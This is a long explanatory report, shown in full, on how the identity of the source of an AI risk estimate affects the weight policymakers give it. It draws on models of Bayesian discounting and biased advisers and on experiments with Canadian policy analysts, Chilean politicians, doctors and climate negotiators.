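# How the source of an AI risk estimate affects the weight policymakers give it

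## What it means to give a risk estimate weight

A risk estimate is any statement of how likely or how severe a harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is. Most policymakers, whether elected politicians, civil servants or regulators, do not produce these estimates themselves. They hear them from people with different knowledge, methods and interests, and have to decide how much to believe them. Experiments and case studies can show whether the identity of the source changes that decision. Whether it should is a question about how to reason from testimony, and much of it can be answered with a little mathematics.

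Governments get most risk estimates from forecasters, developers or external evaluators. Forecasters give numerical probabilities for future events, such as a 5% chance that AI causes a disaster of a given size before a given year. Some sit on panels, and some post predictions on public platforms such as Metaculus. Forecasters with top records in past tournaments are called superforecasters.

Developers, the companies that build and release advanced AI models, more often report a category. A company writes down in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as being able to give substantial help with building a biological weapon. It then tests each new model and announces whether the model has any of those abilities.

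External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test a model or investigate its behaviour. Examples include METR, an American non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government. They typically report how often a model completed a certain kind of task, and under what conditions. Auditors check a developer's safety practices and claims against a stated standard.

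Different sources tend to express risk in different forms, so it is hard to tell from everyday observation which of the two a policymaker is responding to. Suppose a minister hears from a forecasting panel that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 3%, from a company that its new model has reached a "high" biological risk threshold, and from an evaluator that the same model completed 40% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks. She acts on the company's statement and sets the others aside. She may trust the company more, or she may take a declared threshold to mean that something must now be done, whereas she would have to work out for herself what follows from a percentage.

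Officials have preferences about the form in which they receive information. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the forecasting consultants Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin quote an account of Dominic Cummings, a senior adviser in the British government during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to that account, some of the most useful material he received was explanations of how the epidemic worked, rather than forecasts. An official with that preference would neglect a probability given without an explanation, regardless of its source.

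A source effect, in the strict sense, is the difference in how people respond to the same content when it carries a different author's name. To test for one, a researcher has to change only the name.

### Weight, stated credibility and formal standing

Weight is the share of the distance from a person's first belief to a source's estimate that the person moves after hearing it:

weight = (final belief − first belief) / (estimate − first belief)

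If an official puts a risk at 2%, hears an estimate of 10% and settles on 4%, she has moved two of the eight points towards the estimate and given it a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she did not move, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the estimate. If she distrusts the source and moves away from its estimate, the weight is negative. Psychologists who study advice-taking often record negative weights as zero, which makes people look a little more receptive than they are.

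Average weights can also hide differences between people. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice-taking studies and found that weights clustered at 0 (ignoring the advice), at 1 (adopting it outright), and somewhere in between. An average of 0.5 might therefore describe a group of officials who all moved halfway towards the estimate, or one in which half ignored it and half adopted it outright, and these two groups would argue about policy very differently.

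The definition works best for forecasters' estimates, which are already numbers. To measure the weight given to a threshold announcement, a researcher must first know what probability the listener infers from it, and two listeners can infer quite different probabilities.

Stated credibility is how trustworthy people say a source is. It differs from weight because a person can call a source trustworthy and still keep her old opinion. Experiments have found that a source's stated credibility does not always match how much it persuades people.

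Formal standing is the role that a law or procedure gives to a source's findings, whatever individual officials think of them. For example, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already uses performance on benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI models, to classify levels of risk. An official who thinks a benchmark is worthless may still have to apply a rule that depends on it.

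### Why a careful listener discounts

Some discounting is plain good sense. Think of a report as the sum of the truth, the source's bias and random error. The listener does not know any of the three exactly. Let τ be the spread of her prior, that is, how unsure she is of her first belief; let σ be the typical size of the source's random error; and let b be her uncertainty about the source's bias. If the three parts vary independently and follow bell curves, her best weight is

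w = τ² / (τ² + σ² + b²)

The denominator is the total variation in what she might hear, and the numerator is the part that comes from the world rather than the source. So when a report differs from what she expected, w is the share of the difference that she should attribute to the truth being different from what she expected. It rises when she knows little herself, and falls when the source is erratic or its motives are unclear.

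AI risk estimates often differ by factors of ten or a hundred, so this example uses base-10 log odds, on which each whole step is a tenfold change. Odds of 1 to 1,000 become −3 and odds of 1 to 10 become −1. A regulator starts at 1 to 1,000 with τ = 1, meaning that odds ten times higher or lower would not greatly surprise her. A source with σ = 0.5 then reports odds of 1 to 10.

If she is certain that the source has no bias, b is 0 and her weight is 1/1.25, or 0.8. She moves 1.6 of the 2 steps and ends at a probability of about 3.8%. If she thinks the source might well be off by a factor of ten in either direction, b is 1 and her weight drops to 1/2.25, or 0.44. The same report then leads her to a probability of about 0.8%, roughly one fifth as large.

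More reports from the same source reduce the random error, σ, but not the source's bias, b. If τ and b are both 1, the regulator's weight can't exceed 0.5, however many reports she receives from that source. Adding a second source whose biases are unrelated to the first's can raise the combined weight she gives their reports above that limit.

The measured weight also depends on the scale. In log odds, the two versions of the regulator have weights of 0.8 and 0.44. In percentage points, the weights for the same changes of mind are 0.41 and 0.07. A study that uses percentage points could conclude that officials almost ignored an estimate when, in log odds, which suit small risks better, they had moved almost halfway towards it.

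Unlike in the formula, the weight real listeners give a report depends on how far it lies from their first belief. Himmelstein describes a task in which people estimated distances between European capitals and gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own guess or very far from it. This matters for AI because an official who starts at one in a million and hears one in ten may treat the gap itself as evidence that something is wrong with the source.

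### Expected bias and statements against interest

So far the regulator has suspected a bias without knowing its direction, but often she has a view on the direction too. She then corrects the estimate before she weighs it, raising it if she thinks the source understated the risk and lowering it if she thinks the source overstated it. A correction of half a step on the log scale is a factor of about three.

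| What the regulator thinks of the source | Weight from the formula | Report after her correction (log odds) | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias (b = 0) | 0.80 | −1.0 | 3.8% |
| Bias of unknown direction (b = 1) | 0.44 | −1.0 | 0.8% |
| Probably understates by 0.5 (b = 1) | 0.44 | −0.5 | 1.3% |
| Probably exaggerates by 0.5 (b = 1) | 0.44 | −1.5 | 0.5% |

The last two rows show why a statement against interest, a claim that would harm its maker if others believed it, deserves more belief. The source reports the same figure in both rows, and the regulator considers it equally competent. Yet her final risk estimate is almost three times as high when she thinks the source would rather have reported a smaller risk. An experimenter who applied the definition of weight to these two cases would record 0.56 and 0.33, and might wrongly attribute the difference to perceived expertise.

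An experiment in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) supports splitting credibility this way. Participants valued hypothetical used cars, given the standard list price and estimates from people who had inspected the cars. The inspectors ranged from an ordinary driver to an expert mechanic, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or neutral. An inspector's expertise mainly determined how much weight participants gave the estimate, while suspected bias led them to adjust the estimate itself. Bias therefore mattered more when the inspector was an expert, because the adjusted estimate got more weight.

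The arithmetic above has the same property, because the regulator multiplies her correction for bias by the weight she gives the estimate. If she expects a bias of half a step, she corrects by 0.4 of a step when the weight is 0.8 and by 0.22 when it is 0.44. If this pattern carries over from cars to AI, suspicion about motives should matter most for estimates from developers, because they know their own models best.

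Birnbaum and Stegner also varied whether people judged from the buyer's or the seller's point of view. Buyers gave more weight to the lower of two estimates, and sellers gave more weight to the higher one. An industry minister and a safety regulator might likewise give more weight to different estimates from the same set, even if they agree about which sources are competent.

The closest model for a threshold announcement, which is a yes-or-no report, comes from the study of newspapers. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) models a newspaper that receives a noisy signal of which presidential candidate is better and endorses the Democrat if the signal exceeds a cutoff. A left-leaning newspaper has a low cutoff for Democrats, so readers learn little when it endorses one. By the model's formula, an endorsement of the Democrat carries about 0.2 units of information from a newspaper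 that endorses Democrats 90% of the time, and about 1.5 units from one that does so 17% of the time.

Knight and Chiang tested the idea on daily survey data from the American elections of 2000 and 2004. They estimated that the *New York Times*'s predictable endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 persuaded fewer than 1% of its readers, while surprising endorsements by the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* persuaded about 3%. The pattern is only suggestive, because it lost statistical significance when they judged a paper's leaning by the residents of its market instead of its readers. It also may not carry over from voters choosing a president to officials reading a safety report.

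If an AI company is reluctant to declare its own product dangerous, it will require strong evidence before announcing that a risk threshold has been reached, but little before announcing that it hasn't. Only the alarming announcement is therefore informative. This assumes that the listener knows which way the company leans. Some observers read developers' warnings as candour against their own interest, while others read them as advertising for a powerful product. An official who can't decide between these readings faces a large bias whose direction she doesn't know, so she can't correct for it and gives the warning less weight.

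### Calvert's argument for biased advisers

If a surprising statement from a biased source is so informative, a leader might do well to seek out biased sources. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) made that argument about political advice. It showed that, under certain reasonable circumstances, a rational decision maker should consult sources that favour what they already favour, a practice called "bolstering" or selective exposure that is usually seen as a vice. The result holds even if biased advice is no cheaper and has no value of its own. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

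A leader who likes a project would drop it only on strong evidence. An adviser who also likes the project will advise against it only on strong evidence, so he says "no" in just the cases where she ought to change her mind. A neutral adviser may say "no" on evidence too weak to outweigh her reasons for liking the project.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert with a model that lets us calculate how an adviser's leaning affects the value of his advice. If a project's unknown merit is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the leader adds 0.3 because she favours it, then without advice she goes ahead and expects a benefit of 0.30. A neutral adviser raises that to 0.40, and one who shares her leaning raises it to 0.42. An adviser who leans the other way by 0.5 objects so readily that she would go ahead regardless, so his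 advice is worth nothing to her.

So the argument favours advisers who share the leader's bias, though in this example they are only slightly more useful than a neutral adviser. For AI, it implies that an official who wants development to continue has good reason to listen when a developer warns of danger, and can reasonably disregard a campaigner who always does. By the same reasoning, an official who already wants restrictions would learn most from a campaigner who examined a model and found it harmless.

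Letterie and Swank point out that a leader who needs parliament's approval also has to persuade it, and that an adviser closer to the median member is more useful for this. So the source a government cites in public, such as in an official document, may not be the one it would have learned the most from.

### The grounds for credibility

People usually justify trust in a source by its expertise, its access to the system in question, its independence or its track record, and no source of AI risk estimates offers all four. Expertise and access reduce random error. Independence reduces both the bias a listener should expect and her uncertainty about that bias. A track record lets her estimate the source's errors and biases from past cases instead of guessing at them from credentials and motives.

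Forecasters are strongest on track record and usually on independence. IFP argues that outsiders can score forecasters, whereas experts have to be judged by their publications and affiliations. But forecasters' advantage is smaller than often claimed. The best amateurs were widely said to beat American intelligence analysts by 30%. Leech and Yagudin traced that claim to an unpublished study that had combined the two groups' answers by different methods. A fair comparison left a gap of 10%, which was not statistically significant. Leech and Yagudin sell forecasts for a living, so this finding goes somewhat against their own interest.

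Forecasters have less access to inside information than insiders do. American intelligence agencies were warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from early December 2021, but Metaculus users did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022. Forecasters without inside information from AI companies may be at a similar disadvantage. A good record of forecasting elections and epidemics is also only indirect evidence of skill at predicting an unprecedented catastrophe.

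Developers have the expertise and nearly all the access, but they lack independence, which can distort their claims even when their data are accurate. Salaudeen and colleagues describe companies that make broad claims about a model after testing it on something narrow. Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that even experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. They argue that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and gives little support to a claim about general reasoning. They discuss claims about capability, but developers can also claim that a model is safe when their tests are too narrow to show it.

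External evaluators and auditors combine technical expertise with some independence from the company. But their access often depends on what the developer agrees to show them, and METR and the UK AI Security Institute are only a few years old, so they have short track records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and audit roles, and terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. It also calls for work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, and says auditors should be able to set their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked.

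Policymakers thus repeatedly have to choose between someone who knows more and someone with less to gain. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to drop the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful.

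An official can also rely less on the source by looking at the evidence herself. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Each answer she can verify lowers her σ or her b, so who made the claim matters less to her judgment. This method works well for test results but helps much less with a forecast about 2050, where she can inspect little beyond the forecaster's reasons and past scores.

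## Identical research under different names

Researchers have tested whether the source of a text affects how people judge it by giving officials, politicians and doctors identical texts under different names. None of the texts concerned AI, but these experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the source. Their results conflict. Canadian civil servants found the same research far more credible when it seemed to come from a university. Chilean politicians said that academics were more trustworthy than interest groups, but their judgment of a policy did not clearly depend on who was named as its critic.

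### Canadian policy analysts

Policy analysts are civil servants who sift research and brief senior officials and ministers. Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, asked analysts in the government of British Columbia to read research summaries on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax rule that lets couples share their income to pay less tax. The summaries came from academics, think tanks and advocacy groups that publish research. Half the analysts saw the true authors, while the rest saw the same summaries with the authorship reassigned at random. The analysts rated each summary on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all".

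A summary from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, covered the effects of raising the province's minimum wage. Analysts who saw it attributed to the institute gave it the lowest average credibility rating of all the minimum wage texts. When Doberstein attributed it to University of Toronto academics, the odds of a higher credibility rating rose by nearly 300%, as he reports in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* A paper by University of Toronto economists scored very well under their own names, but when he attributed it to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

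These two effects are closer in size than they look, because a 300% rise multiplies the odds by four and a 68% fall divides them by about three. How much each effect changes the share of analysts who find a text credible depends on the starting share. If 30% of analysts had called the Fraser Institute text at least somewhat credible under its own name, the university's name would have raised that share to about 63%. If 80% had said the same of the Toronto paper, the think tank's name would have cut the share to about 56%.

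Doberstein offers these two texts as examples, so the typical shift may be smaller. He also found that analysts ranked advocacy groups, such as the Canadian Labour Congress and the Canadian Federation of Independent Business, below think tanks, but he doesn't give the size of their penalty in his article.

Doberstein later repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, according to UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016). Across the four provincial governments studied, 701 analysts took part. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016) describes an overall "credibility bonus" for academic research and a "credibility penalty" for think tanks and advocacy groups, regardless of content. The published replication, *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (Doberstein, 2017), confirmed the original findings, including that analysts gave much less credibility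 to sources they saw as more ideological.

That last finding suggests that the analysts may have had good reason for some of their discounting. If they expect a right-leaning think tank to find harm in a higher minimum wage, they learn little when it does, much as Knight and Chiang's readers learned little from a predictable endorsement. The analysts also read short summaries and could not check the data or methods, so the author's name was a clue to the quality of the underlying work.

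Doberstein thinks analysts are prudent to doubt organisations whose conclusions always fit their ideology, but he suspects that they go too far and give academics "a free pass". His experiments don't show how much discounting would have been right. They measured only how credible the analysts found the research, so an analyst could have called the Fraser Institute text "somewhat not credible" and still come away more worried about the minimum wage.

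### Chilean politicians

Cruz, in *Unreliable yet influential?*, measured both stated credibility and persuasion. In spring 2022 he surveyed about 300 Chilean politicians, roughly 13% of those he tried to reach. About 93% of them held local office, so the results apply more to mayors and councillors than to national legislators.

Cruz first measured how much the politicians trusted information from six sources, on a scale from 1 to 7. Because politicians may not want to admit to trusting a lobby, he asked them how much a politician in a similar position would trust each source. Academics from the University of Chile scored 5.9, the government's Environmental Evaluation Service 5.2, the environmental group Oceana 4.4, and the Association of Private Banks 3.6. On average, the interest groups scored 4.3 and the other two sources 5.5. Trust also varied with ideology, with left-wing politicians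 giving the Union of Bank Workers 4.9 and right-wing politicians giving it 3.9.

The politicians then read three short texts about invented policies based on real proposals. Each text described a policy's benefits and then a criticism, and only the critic's name varied:

- A law limiting new buildings in cities had reduced crowding and pollution, but new research showed a worrying effect on housing prices.
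- Investment in nuclear energy had increased supply and lowered prices, but a study had detected harm to plants and animals near the plant.
- Longer bank opening hours had helped thousands of people use banking services, but the critic claimed that the rule harmed the banks' operations and their employees' well-being.

After each text, the politicians rated the policy from 1 to 10. If they gave more weight to critics they trusted, the policy should have scored lower when the more trusted critic attacked it. A positive difference in the table means that it did. The intervals are calculated from the coefficients and standard errors in Cruz's appendix, which adjust for the politicians' experience.

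| Policy | More trusted critic (trust; policy's score) | Less trusted critic (trust; policy's score) | Difference in policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building limits | University of Chile (5.9; 5.5) | Fictional housing association (5.2; 5.4) | −0.06 | −0.61 to 0.49 |
| Nuclear energy | Environmental Evaluation Service (5.2; 3.8) | Oceana (4.7; 4.3) | 0.52 | −0.07 to 1.11 |
| Bank opening hours | Union of Bank Workers (4.6; 5.8) | Association of Private Banks (3.6; 6.2) | 0.36 | −0.19 to 0.91 |

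None of the three differences is statistically significant, and Cruz concludes that interest groups were no less persuasive than academics or the government agency. But two of the three differences are in the direction we would expect from the trust ratings. Cruz describes the banking result as the opposite of what we would expect from those ratings, which seems to be a slip. He hypothesised that criticism from a more trusted source would lower a policy's score more, and the policy did score lower when the union criticised it. The banking comparison was also between two interest groups, so it can't show whether politicians treat interest groups differently from neutral sources.

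The average of the three differences, weighted toward the more precise ones, is 0.26 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.59. Cruz's standard errors imply that the policy scores had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Researchers often call half a standard deviation a moderate effect, which here would be about 1.1 points. The interval for the average excludes an effect that large, although the interval for nuclear energy alone just reaches it. An effect half that size remains possible. With samples of around 240, each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.8 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

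The experiment also can't show how much weight politicians gave each source, because every politician read a criticism and Cruz could not measure how far the criticisms moved anyone. Suppose that a politician who fully believed a criticism would lower her score by two points. If she gives academics a weight of 0.6 and interest groups half that, she lowers her score by 1.2 points when the critic is an academic and by 0.6 points when the critic is an interest group. The difference of 0.6 points is right at the edge of the averaged interval, so the politicians could have given interest groups about half as much weight as academics without the experiment detecting it.

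Cruz also compared each politician's trust in the critic with the score that politician gave the policy, and found no significant relationship. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of randomly assigned names. Politicians who rate sources generously may also rate policies generously, which would hide any tendency to mark a policy down when a trusted critic attacks it.

The experiment also did not compare the two sources with the widest gap in trust, academics and the banks' association. Cruz explains that he did not foresee so large a gap, and that politicians would have found it odd to hear from a banking lobby about urban housing. The critics in the experiment also took fairly predictable positions, and he suggests that a surprising one, such as a business lobby supporting higher taxes on its own sector, might have produced a stronger source effect.

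### Doctors and company funding

Medical researchers have studied how doctors respond when a company pays for the evidence about its own product, and AI developers' risk estimates raise the same problem. The comparison is imperfect, because doctors are not policymakers and prescribing a drug is a different decision from regulating a technology.

For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues had 269 American specialists in internal medicine each read summaries of three trials of invented drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. They varied the trials' rigour at random, through features such as sample size, blinding and length of follow-up. They also varied the funding statement, so that some summaries named no funder, others named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical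 research agency, and the rest named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But at any given level of rigour, they had less confidence in company-funded trials. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) write in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* that the doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, notes that the doctors discounted even large, well-designed trials if a company had funded them. This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding.

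*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the experiment, points out that the doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures. Doctors who know this will probably pay more attention to the funding statement than they would in their own practice.

Researchers concealed the purpose of two later experiments from participants, and neither experiment found a clear effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real company-funded trials with favourable results. Some doctors saw no funding statement, some saw the company's name, and some also saw the authors' financial ties to it. On a scale from 0 to 10, naming the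 company changed confidence by 0.2 points (interval −0.6 to 1.0). Adding the authors' ties changed it by −0.4 points compared with no statement (interval −1.3 to 0.4). The researchers had planned the experiment to detect only large differences, so they could have missed a modest drop in confidence.

*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) gives a more precise estimate, based on 393 Dutch psychiatrists who each read about one trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. They rated the trial's credibility at an average of 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not. The interval excludes a penalty of more than about half a point. Yet the psychiatrists distrusted company funding in general, even though they did not apply that distrust to the trial they read. When the researchers asked afterwards whether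 a drug company can influence a study's results, the psychiatrists' agreement averaged 8.0 out of 10.

The Dutch experiment also bears on statements against interest. Half the psychiatrists read that the new drug beat an established one, and half read that it was no more effective and had important side effects. They rated the unfavourable result 0.81 points more credible. This difference was about the same with and without company funding, although a careful reader should have found an unfavourable result especially credible when it went against the interests of the company funding the trial.

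### How large the discount should be

The argument for discounting company-funded research is that readers can't see some of its possible flaws. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a post on a health policy blog, lists withheld data, unpublished negative results and ghostwritten papers. If these are more common when a company pays, readers should discount a company's trial even if its published methods look as good as those of other trials. The post also warns that well-known scandals don't establish how common the problem is, and that other funders may have conflicts too.

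Barrios and colleagues combined reviews from medical journals and found that company-sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times as likely as others to report statistically significant results in the sponsor's favour. The difference was much larger in observational studies, where researchers analyse what happened without assigning treatments, than in randomised trials. In observational studies, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times as high with company sponsorship. Readers therefore have good reason to discount sponsored results more heavily when the method left researchers more choices. Something similar may hold for AI developers, who have more room to favour themselves when they choose and interpret their own tests than when they run a fixed test that others designed.

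In their own experiment, Barrios and colleagues asked economists and members of the American public how much they trusted a finding, then disclosed a conflict of interest and asked how it changed their trust. Trust fell by 28% on average. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced it by 37%, and a fee of $1 million by only 44%. Control over the data mattered more than the size of the payment. When a company supplied the data and kept a right to review the paper, trust fell by 52%, but when it gave up that right, trust rose by 12%. If officials react in the same way, an external evaluator could lose much of its credibility by letting the developer review its report before publication. However, participants in this experiment also knew its purpose, which may have enlarged the effects.

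The 28% fall understates how much less these readers valued conflicted research, because they already suspected some conflicts before being told of any. Allowing for this, Barrios and colleagues estimate that a conflicted paper is worth 39% less than an identical paper without a conflict. To see how the two figures fit together, suppose that a clean paper is worth 1, a conflicted one is worth 0.61, and 39% of papers have conflicts, the share the researchers found in the *American Economic Review*. A reader who doesn't know whether a paper has a conflict should value it at about 0.85. If she learns that it does, her valuation drops to 0.61, a fall of 28%.

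The same reasoning may explain the French result. A doctor who reads a favourable drug trial with no funding statement may assume that a company paid for it, so naming the company would tell her little. An experiment that compared an AI developer's risk estimate with an anonymous one could have the same problem, because officials might guess that the anonymous estimate also came from a company.

### Why the Canadian and Chilean results may differ

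The small size of the Chilean survey can't explain the whole difference. By a standard conversion, the shifts in Doberstein's two examples equal about 0.76 and 0.63 standard deviations. On Cruz's policy scale, those would be shifts of 1.7 and 1.4 points, both outside all three of his intervals. Names therefore had less effect on Chilean politicians' support for a policy than on Canadian analysts' ratings of those two texts.

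The most obvious reason is that the two researchers asked different questions. People asked whether a claim is credible are likely to think about its author, but when asked whether a policy is good, they also consider everything else they care about. A mayor may fully believe a university's warning about housing prices and still support building limits because she cares more about pollution. Her score for the policy would then change only slightly, even if she gave one critic much more weight than another.

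Different questions can't fully explain the results, because the Dutch psychiatrists also rated credibility and still ignored the source of funding. How the names were presented may also matter. Doberstein's analysts read several texts on the same subject from different kinds of author, and each of Kesselheim's doctors read three trials with different funding statements. People can hardly miss contrasting names when they see them side by side. The French and Dutch doctors read only one summary each, and the Chilean politicians saw one critic for each policy. But the Chileans had rated their trust in those critics earlier in the same survey, which should have made the names harder to overlook.

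If comparing estimates draws attention to their sources, an official will discount a developer's risk estimate more when it appears in a briefing beside an outside evaluator's than when it appears alone. No one has tested this with AI risk estimates.

The two groups also do different work. Analysts assess research for a living and may have firm habits about which publishers to trust, whereas politicians must weigh research against the interests of their voters. Cruz found no difference between how experienced and new politicians responded to the names, so a few years of contact with lobbyists in office does not seem to produce the analysts' habits.

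Participants in all these experiments had to read the text, whoever had written it, but officials at work can choose what to read. *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, by Hawkins, reports a trial that varied who invited more than 2,000 Peruvian government officials to use a website summarising over 400 studies. Officials showed far more interest when American students invited them than when Peruvian students did, while the messenger's gender made no difference. An official who ignores an invitation never sees the evidence behind it, so experiments that put the text in front of everyone may understate how much the source matters.

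## How far officials move toward any outside estimate

If an official would give a trusted source a weight of only 0.2, a less trusted source can reduce that weight by at most 0.2, unless it pushes her away from the estimate. To judge how much the source matters, we therefore need to know how far officials move toward an estimate when they have no special reason to distrust its source. The most useful measurements come from climate policy, development aid and education. They suggest that officials often give more weight to their own opinion than to the evidence.

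### Climate negotiators in Paris

Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris (COP21) for *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017). More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

The interviewers first asked how much the world would warm by 2100 if countries carried out the emissions pledges they had made for the conference. Each person gave a probability for warming of less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and more than 4°C. The median probability for less than 2°C was 8%, although the Paris agreement aims to keep warming well below that level. The interviewers then described a path on which global emissions stayed roughly constant for the rest of the century, and showed a chart of the warming that 30 climate models projected for it. The models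 came from the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Finally, they asked for the four probabilities again, based on "the projections we have just shown you".

People who took that question literally would have repeated the models' answer. Only 19% did so, even roughly, while 61% moved in the models' direction and 18% left all four probabilities unchanged. On average, the new answers stayed closer to people's first beliefs than to the forecasts, which implies a weight below 0.5 on the forecasts. The people who kept their probabilities and those who roughly repeated the models' answer resemble the clusters at weights of 0 and 1 that Himmelstein found in other studies of advice.

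The answers don't perfectly measure how much weight negotiators gave the models, because the first question left future emissions open and the second had them assume constant emissions. A negotiator who had expected deep cuts after 2030 should have revised her answer even if she gave the models no weight. Because some people had this additional reason to change their answers, it is more striking that so many changed them so little.

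Bosetti and colleagues also randomly varied which chart people saw. All three versions showed the models' average and a box covering 90% of their estimates. One added a dot for each model outside the box, and another added a dot for every model. People who saw every model were more likely to move towards the forecasts, except in their estimates for warming above 4°C. Yet people rated the three charts as equally credible, at an average of 4.6 out of 7.

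A forecasting panel on AI could likewise publish each member's estimate next to the median, but it might not get the same benefit. Climate models mostly agree that the world will warm by a few degrees, whereas an official who sees AI estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand could take that as a reason to ignore them all.

The researchers later put the main questions to more than 100 MBA students from European business schools, who had spent months preparing to play national delegates in a mock negotiation. The students started with beliefs similar to the officials' but ended closer to the models' forecasts, and 25% adopted the forecasts almost exactly. The most detailed chart had no clear advantage with the students, so their responses may be a poor guide to which formats work on officials.

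Confidence may explain part of the gap. The policymakers' median confidence in their first answers was 5 out of 7, and the students' was 4. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the most confident ended furthest from the models. Negotiators ended further away still, but their confidence made no difference. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have hesitated to report a belief that differed from their country's negotiating position. An official whose government has publicly committed to rapid AI development could feel a similar pressure, whoever produced the risk estimate.

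### Good news and imprecise results

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) calculated weights with the formula in this report's first section. They surveyed 400 people at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which finance projects in poorer countries, and at workshops the two banks ran. About a fifth were civil servants, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest worked for aid agencies or as researchers.

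Participants estimated how far a hypothetical programme, such as paying families to keep their children in school, would raise enrolment from 90%. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects, so Vivalt and Coville could see how sure each person was. The researchers then showed them two invented studies, one with a result two percentage points above or below the participant's own estimate, and asked for their beliefs again.

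The weights again clustered around 0 and 1, but only 55% fell between those values. Vivalt and Coville think that some of the weights outside that range reflect imprecise use of the on-screen sliders. After excluding the most extreme answers, they found that participants gave about 0.17 more weight to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones. When they kept only weights between 0 and 1, the difference shrank to less than 0.1 and was no longer statistically significant.

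Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is and so how much weight it deserves, although only one of three tests of this was statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, someone with both biases would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points, when the evidence justified 4.1. This person would also be overconfident, with a 95% interval 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

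The same people did respond to imprecision when they had money to allocate. In another part of the survey, 308 participants divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Wide confidence intervals cut the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, while larger effects raised it by 7.1 points. So officials can hold back money because a result is imprecise, even if they don't fully allow for the imprecision in their beliefs.

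The civil servants knew less about the programmes than the researchers did, yet they expected larger effects and were surer of them. They still gave the new results more weight than the researchers did. But in Paris, the officials changed their views least. The civil servants at the workshops were judging a hypothetical programme and had no national position to defend, which may have made it easier for them to change their minds.

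In *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, Nakajima (2021) asked 2,079 people in American state and local education agencies to predict how much charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, would raise maths scores in a city. Some then saw a prediction by other officials, and others saw an estimate by researchers. Six weeks later, the average official gave the research a weight of nearly 0.2, meaning that their prediction had moved almost a fifth of the way toward the researchers' estimate.

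The officials responded more to researchers than to their peers, but this difference can't be attributed to the source alone because the estimates also differed. The researchers' figure was 0.25 standard deviations and the peers' was 0.04. The researchers' estimate produced a large and lasting change only when officials also read a short, plain explanation of how the researchers had obtained it. If AI risk estimates work the same way, a probability published without an explanation may lose most of its influence within weeks, even with officials who trust the forecaster.

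### What a local expert's advice is worth

In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (2024), Vivalt, Coville and KC studied how officials weigh advice against formal evidence. They asked 172 civil servants and aid agency staff to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical programmes. Each programme came with an evaluation, and the researchers varied its method, location, precision and estimated effect on school enrolment. They also varied whether a local expert recommended the programme.

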